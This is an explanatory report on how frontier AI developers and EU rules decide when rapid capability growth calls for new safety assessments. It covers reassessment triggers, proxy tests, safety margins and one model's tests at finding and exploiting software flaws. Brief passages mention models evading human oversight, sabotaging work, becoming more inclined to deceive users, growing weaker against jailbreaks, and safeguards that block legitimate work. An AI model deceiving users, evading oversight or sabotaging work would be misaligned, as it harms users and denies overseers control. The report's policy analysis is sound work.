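# Internal governance when a deployed AI system's capabilities grow rapidly

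## Background: how a model's abilities change after release

Internal governance is the set of rules and roles an AI company uses to decide whether to train, use, sell or withdraw a model. These decisions are unusually difficult because the product may change within a few months of approval. The developer may start selling a noticeably more capable model under nearly the same name, or add new tools to the existing one, while customers learn to get more out of it.

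A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products run on large language models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical values called weights. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Later the developer applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. The developer also trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The weights stop changing when training stops. Customers' conversations with the model do not alter them, so heavy use alone does not make a model more capable.

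### From training to release

After training a model and before releasing it, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and puts safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm: refusals, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on access, and security controls against theft of the weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety rules by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical. Developers publish much of what they find in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on the model's biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, on safeguards, and on the company's own use of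 the model, and it includes a log of later changes to the document.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems for real work, often before release. External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. Internal use can be substantial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. METR found Anthropic staff working with models that customers could not buy. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three such models finished training between July and October 2026, and all three were still unreleased when METR reported on November 5.

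External deployment can also happen in stages. OpenAI first gave a limited set of organisations access to *GPT-6 Astra*, its flagship model of September 2026, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers over the following days. Release is therefore more a series of expansions in access than a single event, and a developer can learn something at each step.

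### Four sources of growth

People may become able to do more with a deployed system because the developer trains the model further, someone gives it new tools or better surrounding software, users find better ways to draw out its existing abilities, or the developer replaces it with a successor under the same product name. These changes often happen together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Further training changes a model's weights. A developer can take a model already in service, train it further with reinforcement learning or on new material, and replace the old version with the result. The new version may differ in ways the developer didn't intend, and some of its abilities may be worse. Versions of a model can also differ before release. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that an early version of one Anthropic model, tested by METR, was stronger at AI research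 than the variant Anthropic later sold. The two versions therefore differed in an ability that safety assessments have to measure.

Tools can extend what a model does without changing its weights. A language model by itself produces text. The software around it, known as a scaffold or harness, may connect it to a web browser or let it run code, return the results to it, and keep it working through many steps. With access to a computer, the same model can do things it could previously only describe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recounts that language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, and that by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, use computers and act over many steps. Better models and better tools both contributed to that change, and their effects are hard to separate even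 in a single product launch. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding product, alongside GPT-6 Astra and reported that tasks on a test of web use finished 1.9 times as fast as with the previous model and setup. That figure measures only speed, and it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Testers do this deliberately. Before METR measures a model, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. Users do it less systematically but for much longer. They learn which instructions work, break a job into parts, or have the model try several times and keep the best attempt. A test result can therefore fall short of what people later achieve with the same model, even though its weights haven't changed. OpenAI's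 *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

The most visible growth comes when a successor replaces a model, although product names can make that growth look smaller than it is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) kept the names of the company's two tiers and changed the number in front of them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the new Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on its combined index of test results. The cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, roughly matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, so by November many more users could afford an ability that had been expensive in September.

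GPT-6.2 Astra gained only five index points, but it was also the first model OpenAI released externally that met the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. The same system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw the models become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. A model can therefore cross a safety threshold with only a modest gain on a general index, and it can be worse than its predecessor in some respects while being better in most.

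Only further training and replacement change the model itself, and the developer decides when to put the new weights into service. It has much less control over tools that customers build or prompting methods that spread among users, and it may learn of these only by watching how people use the system.

Access needs to be treated separately from ability, because a customer can become able to do more even when the model has not improved. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so someone who moves from Fable to Mythos can do more in those fields.

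### The pace

Epoch AI, one of the two research organisations whose figures are quoted most often, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has found that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. The series starts at about 137 with OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 two years later. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. However, a high score does not guarantee competence at a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch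 expects of its employees when tested on Epoch's own office tasks.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It establishes how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The uncertainty range for the second figure was 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

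*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Growth can look faster within a single company than across the industry. In its November 5 report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a plausible range of 1.5 to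 2.8.

All these series compare successive models rather than following one deployed model from month to month. METR (2026) revised its figures for existing models in January because it had moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software, and it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The trend lines therefore give a fair idea of how much capability customers gain when a successor arrives, but not of how much a model gains in service from new tools and more practised users. A company that wants to know this about its own product has to measure it separately.

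### Safety policies and the laws that require them

Developers deal with such growth mainly through safety policies, which are published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its own policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such a policy, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies.

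Under the usual policy, a developer describes a level of ability, called a capability threshold, that calls for stronger safeguards. It then assesses whether its models have reached or are approaching that level. If they have reached it, the developer must have the stronger safeguards in place before going further. Most thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For example, one threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make or obtain biological weapons.

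When safeguards are required depends on the model's capability level. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Not all companies' policies include every part of this approach. Of the twelve policies METR counted, all provided for safeguards on deployment, nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

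Anthropic's assessment of the policy after two and a half years was mixed. The policy had led the company to build better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and the company put stricter protections into force in May 2025. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous in practice than on paper, and in some cases Anthropic could tell that a model was close to a threshold but not whether it had passed it.

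What began as a voluntary practice is becoming a legal duty:

- California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.
- The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
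- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires frontier developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules. The framework addresses severe harms, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might circumvent human oversight.

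### What an approval covers

When a developer approves a model under rules of this kind, it accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The evidence for that decision covers a particular combination of weights, tools, amount of elicitation, safeguards and users, any of which can change while the approval stands. OpenAI makes some allowance for this by committing to record its reasons for accepting a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. Noticing that one of these conditions has occurred is harder than writing it down, particularly when the change is in what customers have learned to do with the model.

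Gathering new evidence also takes time. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and the company noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer therefore has to decide, usually with incomplete evidence, whether the system in use is still close enough to the one it approved. It needs a rule for which changes require it to make that decision again.

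## Which changes call for a new safety assessment

A material change is a change in a model, its tools or its use that is large enough to undermine the last safety assessment. Nobody can be sure that a change is material until somebody looks at the model again, so developers rely on triggers, which are dates, measurements or events that oblige them to reassess the model. Triggers differ from capability thresholds, which determine the safeguards a model needs once the developer knows what it can do.

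Three kinds of trigger call for a new safety assessment. A calendar trigger fires after a set time, such as six months, even if nothing appears to have happened. A capability or compute trigger fires when a measurement, such as a test score or the amount of computation used in training, passes a set value. An event trigger fires when the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool, opens it to new users or learns of a serious incident.

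Calendar, capability and event triggers all have blind spots. Assessments on a fixed schedule don't depend on measuring capabilities, so they can catch slow growth that nobody was looking for, but they don't become more frequent when models improve faster. A capability trigger tracks the growth itself, but it works only if somebody keeps measuring and the test can still tell strong models apart. An event trigger can easily miss changes made by customers, which are harder for the developer to notice than its own.

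A developer can combine several triggers for a new assessment, as in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote this template for an imaginary company that has to comply with European and Californian rules, and it does not recommend the contents as good practice. The company runs quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, which expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. It also runs them after each phase of post-training, when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks, and before giving new teams access, giving the model new tools, or using it for significant internal operations. METR left the justification for these choices blank, and it would be hard to write because researchers cannot yet say how much risk a doubling adds.

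### The European rules

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, but they must meet the AI Act's duties whether or not they sign. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models under these duties. Google must therefore meet them regardless of what Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework provides.

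Signatories agree to run both lighter tests and full assessments on their models. They run the lighter tests, which may be automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers) or affordances (what the model can reach and act on, such as tools). In a full assessment, they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories add safeguards and repeat the steps. They may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

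A full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. It is due again when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The European Commission gives these examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company expected its own reasoning to fail has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
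- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because methods of testing have improved.

An assessment can therefore expire while the model, its tools and its users all stay the same.

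The deadline depends on who made the change. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the full assessment before offering the changed version on the market. For everything else, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. The looser deadline therefore applies to the growth a company controls least, which is probably unavoidable because the company can't assess in advance what its customers will build.

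The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which METR quotes, treat everything a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. An update with a new name or a higher version number may therefore count as a changed version of the old model. A new model always needs a full assessment before release, but a changed model needs one only if the change is material.

The Code also requires signatories to update their Model Reports at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. These reports describe the signatory's assessment and safeguards, and go to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models. Signatories don't have to update a report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly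 safe or safer".

To claim that status, the developer compares the model with a "safe reference model". The reference must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know it in detail. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the newer model could cause harm. The newer model must also score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially grown. The developer may disregard minor gains that add no material risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

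### OpenAI's version

As of May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to completing a risk assessment and then updating the Model Report for a model under the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples of such changes are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use of the model or an integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

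In any event OpenAI determines once every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's definition.

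Separately from any full assessment, OpenAI "may from time to time" run what it calls light touch evaluations to determine whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. It may do so, for example, when it releases an updated model or when there is reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely, but with some notable differences. The Code requires signatories to deliver an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI commits to deciding whether one is needed. The Code exempts unchanged models, but a change in a model's propensities or affordances ends the exemption. OpenAI's exemption mentions only material changes in capabilities. On that wording, a model that had gained new tools or become more inclined to deceive its users could stay exempt from the six-monthly update,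 though the change might still require an update on other grounds. The Code also requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, whereas OpenAI says only that it may run them. These differences may be a result of summarising, since the framework is a public summary of a longer document, and the Code's own text still applies to OpenAI in Europe. The differences matter more to outsiders, because they have only the summary to hold the company to.

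The exemption for an imminent successor seems reasonable because the successor will get its own full assessment, but this depends on the older model soon falling out of use. If the company keeps selling the older model, that model may drop out of the "most capable" group, and so out of the six-monthly cycle, while customers keep finding new uses for it. Only the event triggers could then prompt a new assessment.

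Flagship models may rarely reach a scheduled check before a successor arrives. The first six-monthly check on GPT-6 Astra would have fallen in March 2027, about four months after its successor arrived. At that pace, nearly all assessment happens before release or in response to event triggers, and scheduled checks mainly prevent neglect of models that stay at the top of a company's range for a long time.

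### Anthropic's reports and its earlier numbers

Anthropic's main assessment covers the company as a whole. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risks of its models and gives the company's reasons for continuing. Unlike system cards, Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. Each one covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models as of a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication, and it may analyse similar models together.

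Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. That is understandable, but it delays coverage of some models. A model that goes on sale the day after the coverage date is not covered by the report published a month later, and the next report may come six months after that. The model could therefore be on sale for about seven months before any Risk Report covers it. In the meantime, the public would have the system card and, in some cases, a separate analysis.

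Anthropic calls that analysis an off-cycle update. The company must produce one when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already published an analysis of certain risks. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (the danger that a trusted model sabotages important work) and automated research and development. The list omits cyberattacks, which OpenAI and the Code both include. The update must address how the new model affects earlier analyses. Under a related rule, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

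Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required one if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, measured by automated tests in risky fields, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second threshold because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment at their discretion.

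The interval between evaluations was originally three months. Anthropic doubled it in October 2024 and gives its reasons on its policy's public history page (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of evaluations at the time had finished three days late, and staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. In the same review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the three-month interval had also pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of evaluating thoroughly and developing better methods.

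A hurried test that underestimates a model is arguably worse than a late one, because it gives false comfort. Anthropic's reasoning was therefore sound, but the timing turned out badly. At the pace of the older, non-reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 1.5 points between checks three months apart. At the pace since September 2024, they rise 7 points between checks six months apart. Anthropic could hardly have known this in October 2024, but it kept six months as the outer limit when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its rules on timing no longer include the fourfold compute trigger.

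The early policy also called for a sixfold buffer to make infrequent tests safe. A test was supposed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold for the result to hold after considerable further scaling. A pass would then have remained valid until a fourfold gain prompted the next test. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the figure with informal forecasts. Without a reliable buffer, setting an interval between tests means guessing how much a model could change before the next one.

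### Growth between checks

Some simple arithmetic shows what such a guess involves. The following cases are illustrations with assumed numbers.

Suppose the ability of a company's newest model, on some measure, doubles every d months, and the company checks it every T months. Between two checks, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). With checks every six months, that factor is about 2.8 if the ability doubles every four months and about 4.1 if it doubles every 89 days. With checks every three months, the factors are about 1.7 and 2.0. To keep growth between checks below a factor of two, the company has to check at intervals shorter than the doubling time.

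This describes a line of successive products, not a single deployed model. A 2.8-fold increase in ability also does not mean that risk rises by the same factor. A model may become much better at long programming tasks without becoming more useful for making weapons, or a small gain may remove the last obstacle to an attack.

Suppose a developer's capability trigger requires a new safety assessment whenever a version scores at least 10% higher than the one before. The developer then releases ten updates, each scoring 8% higher than the last. None of these updates requires a new assessment, but the tenth scores about 2.2 times as high (1.08¹⁰) as the model the developer assessed.

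The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The second update would then be 16.6% above the baseline and trigger an assessment, and the developer would carry out five assessments over ten updates. Actual policies mostly choose the baseline well. In 2025, Anthropic used the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment. The European Commission requires a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code, so a developer that has used the "similarly safe" exemption for one update cannot simply use that update as the baseline for the next. For a time, Anthropic also used a fixed baseline. It reports that when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

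The baseline in Anthropic's current rule on off-cycle updates is less fixed. The rule compares a new model with all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and a system card counts as a public analysis. Ten small updates, each with a system card reporting little change since the last, could therefore raise the baseline ten times. Anthropic would have considered the risks each time, which is much better than no analysis, but the full argument would still not appear until the next Risk Report.

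A percentage also means little unless the scale is known. An ability that doubles every four months grows by 10% about every 17 days. On Epoch's index, a 10% gain over GPT-6 Astra's score would take about 14 months at the recent pace. A developer could use either measure and truthfully say that it reassesses its models at every 10% improvement.

### New tools, lower prices and more users

The definitions are harder to apply when the model itself hardly changes, as when a developer leaves the weights alone but lets the model run code for the first time. The Code clearly covers this case, since the European Commission lists additional tools among its examples, and if the change is material, the developer must complete the full assessment before release. OpenAI's wording covers it if the integration materially increases risk. Anthropic's rule on off-cycle updates is less clear, because it applies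 when the company deploys a significantly more capable model, and someone would have to decide whether an old model with a new tool is one. Anthropic's 2025 policy did count software scaffolding among the improvements that accumulated over six months, and it applied to existing models as well as new ones.

The Code's answer is better because a result obtained without a tool is weak evidence about a model that has it. But if the testers had already given the model the ability to run code, offering that ability to customers changes little. A developer that tests with the tools it expects to add can therefore add them later with less delay. Tools that customers build are harder to foresee. They count as changed integrations under the Code, but the developer's time to respond starts only when it finds out about them.

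A cheaper model of equal ability may increase risk even if it passes every comparison of scores. For example, a user can make six attempts with GPT-6.2 Sol for the price of one with the roughly equal GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that each attempt at some harmful task has an independent 10% chance of success, and that the user can recognise a success. Six attempts then give a 47% chance of at least one success. Sol would not be "significantly more capable" than Astra in the ordinary sense of the words, and it might even look "similarly safe" on benchmarks, but a signatory of the Code would also have to consider whether the lower price gave other reasonable grounds to expect more risk. The European Commission lists scalability as a possible source of risk.

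A lower price can also make a model meet a threshold. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research staff "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do all that work at twenty times the cost of the staff would not meet the cost condition, but an equally capable model at 15% of that price would, because it would cost only three times as much as the staff. A rule that requires a new assessment only when capability increases would not cover this price drop.

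Use can also rise suddenly while the model, its tools and its price stay the same. Each conversation is then as safe as before, but safeguards can fail in more conversations, and a working jailbreak can spread to more people. OpenAI would update its report if the model's use materially increased risk. For signatories of the Code, a material change in use is enough to require an update, and the Code lists the number of users as a source of risk. Anthropic would not have to publish an off-cycle update because of a surge in use alone.

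Repeating the capability tests would achieve little in this case, since the results would be the same. The developer would do better to check whether its monitoring, and the staff who review suspicious accounts, can handle the larger volume. Developers can also count usage exactly, so it would be an easy first choice for a numerical trigger. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission gives a figure for usage in its grounds for a new assessment.

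### Leaving "significantly" undefined

Anthropic's experience gives it reasons to distrust numerical thresholds. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Its threshold for automated research includes a number, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The earlier wording did not make clear whether the doubling referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In July the company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

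Looser wording avoids some of these problems. Staff can consider a dangerous new ability that no existing test measures, and ignore a large gain on a test unrelated to the risk. Looser wording is also harder to game, because there is no fixed threshold, such as 10%, for a product team to stay just below.

But the phrase "significantly more capable" also removes the possibility of a clear failure. Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had finished its evaluations three days late because it had a fixed deadline, and this phrase doesn't set one. Anthropic must publish an off-cycle update only if it decides that a model meets the description. Two careful people could disagree about a given model without either being wrong, and Anthropic has an incentive to decide against an update, since it has a product to launch and would have to write the extra analysis. OpenAI and the Code both use "materially",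 which has the same weakness, though the Code adds examples and a test for similar safety that an auditor could check.

The structure of the 2025 policy avoided much of this choice. Anthropic set figures that made an assessment compulsory, and its Responsible Scaling Officer could use judgement to order further assessments but not to waive required ones. The figures were crude, and fourfold effective compute was hard to measure, but a developer could keep the structure and replace the figures as better measures appeared. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can use its judgement either to require an off-cycle update for a public release or to decide that none is needed. Outsiders can check only the interval of three to six months between Risk Reports without relying on Anthropic's opinion of its own model. At a doubling time of four months, six months allows nearly threefold growth.

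## What an assessment can show when models change quickly

Once a trigger has fired, the developer has to find out whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The developer usually can't test this directly. For example, it can't let a novice try to make a biological weapon with the model's help. Instead, it uses a proxy test, which measures a safer ability that should go along with the dangerous one, such as answering questions about failed laboratory experiments.

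### From a proxy test to a judgment

OpenAI starts with evaluations that it can run at scale before deployment, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. It then checks the results against slower evidence from red-teaming (in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model), consultations with specialists, and tests by outside organisations. Finally, it makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound each test was.

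OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example from biology. At the "High" level, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so it gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It based the score for each test on human experts' performance.

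| Test | Score fixed in advance | Astra's raw score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct answers because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, and a user may find a way around it. On the test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored well below the line without this adjustment and above the line with it. With the adjustment, Astra exceeded the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

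A high score on such tests does not prove that the dangerous ability exists. Someone who can get good written advice about an experiment may still fail to carry it out, and may have no access to the materials. A low score can be more informative if the tested skill is necessary. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, calls such a skill a bottleneck. If the model can't help with the bottleneck, a novice remains stuck, however much the model helps with everything else. But experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, and a model that fails the test might still help in ways nobody tested.

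Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. A proxy test flags 95 of them, but it also flags 270 of the 900 harmless models. Only 26% of the flagged models have the ability (95 of 365), so a flag is weak evidence that a model has it. Of the 635 models that the test clears, only 5 have the ability, which is less than 1%.

Now suppose models have improved and 500 of the 1,000 have the ability. With the same error rates, the test clears 375 models, of which 25, or nearly 7%, are dangerous. The same low score is therefore less reassuring when models in general are closer to the threshold.

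### Lower bounds and safety margins

The example assumes that testers nearly always bring out a dangerous ability when it exists. In practice, completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. OpenAI therefore treats a single elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities, and its system card warns that fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more than the tests did.

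A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, a required gap between the measured score and the score that would cause concern. With refusals counted as correct, Astra was 8.6 points below the line on published protocols. That gap would be large enough if the developer expected better prompts and tools to add three points after release, but not if it expected them to add ten. Setting the margin therefore requires a forecast of how much better users will get at using the model.

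The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a model has improved only slightly, a developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. A large jump in capability requires more experiments. Rapid growth therefore makes assessments take longer when developers have less time for them. The Forum also suggests treating results as valid for a limited period.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability

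OpenAI has treated some models as though they had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because tests gave no good grounds to rule it out. OpenAI's framework gives this "cannot rule out" rule as an example of a safety margin the company has applied, which is weaker than a promise to apply it every time.

Under this rule, the developer accepts one kind of error to avoid another. It will sometimes put strong safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, which hurts customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the new model's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and that they would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

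The rule is meant to keep a developer from missing a danger and leaving a model without the safeguards it needs. Ordinary testing can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks, and that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. These were failures of behaviour rather than a crossed capability threshold, but threshold tests can have similar gaps.

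When a developer is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability, the decision to restrict it depends on the probability and harm of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the harm from leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards, and R the harm from restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)R, or p is greater than R/(R + H). If H is 50 times R, the developer should restrict the model at any probability above about 2%.

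This is a good argument for the rule where the possible harm is very large. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, it would cover almost every strong model, since there is always some prompt that nobody has tried, so somebody has to decide which possibilities are too remote to count. The rule also works only if the developer doesn't treat missing evidence as reassuring, because otherwise it could avoid restrictions by testing less.

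### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI applied the rule to Astra in August 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments, and it tightened its internal controls. On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold.

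Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known vulnerabilities in software that browsers use. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber work, scored 78.5%. Astra's score may partly reflect what testers call contamination, which means the model was trained on the test material or something close to it. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

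OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, well above its predecessor. The older benchmark, on which Astra scored 100%, gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure contamination. With only 20 vulnerabilities, chance alone could also shift the new score by roughly 20 points in either direction. Even so, Astra's clear lead on the new set, which it could not have memorised, is better evidence of its ability than a perfect score on a benchmark it might have seen before.

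Both benchmarks use known flaws, whereas the first condition for Critical concerns unknown ones. Astra found two unknown flaws while working on the new set, but OpenAI also ran a more direct test. Its experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but the rules barred them from suggesting ideas or directions.

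Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they had Astra try again on the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. With a one-day limit, the experts would have wrongly recorded a failure on the browser. They would also have overstated Astra's success if they had checked the result less carefully.

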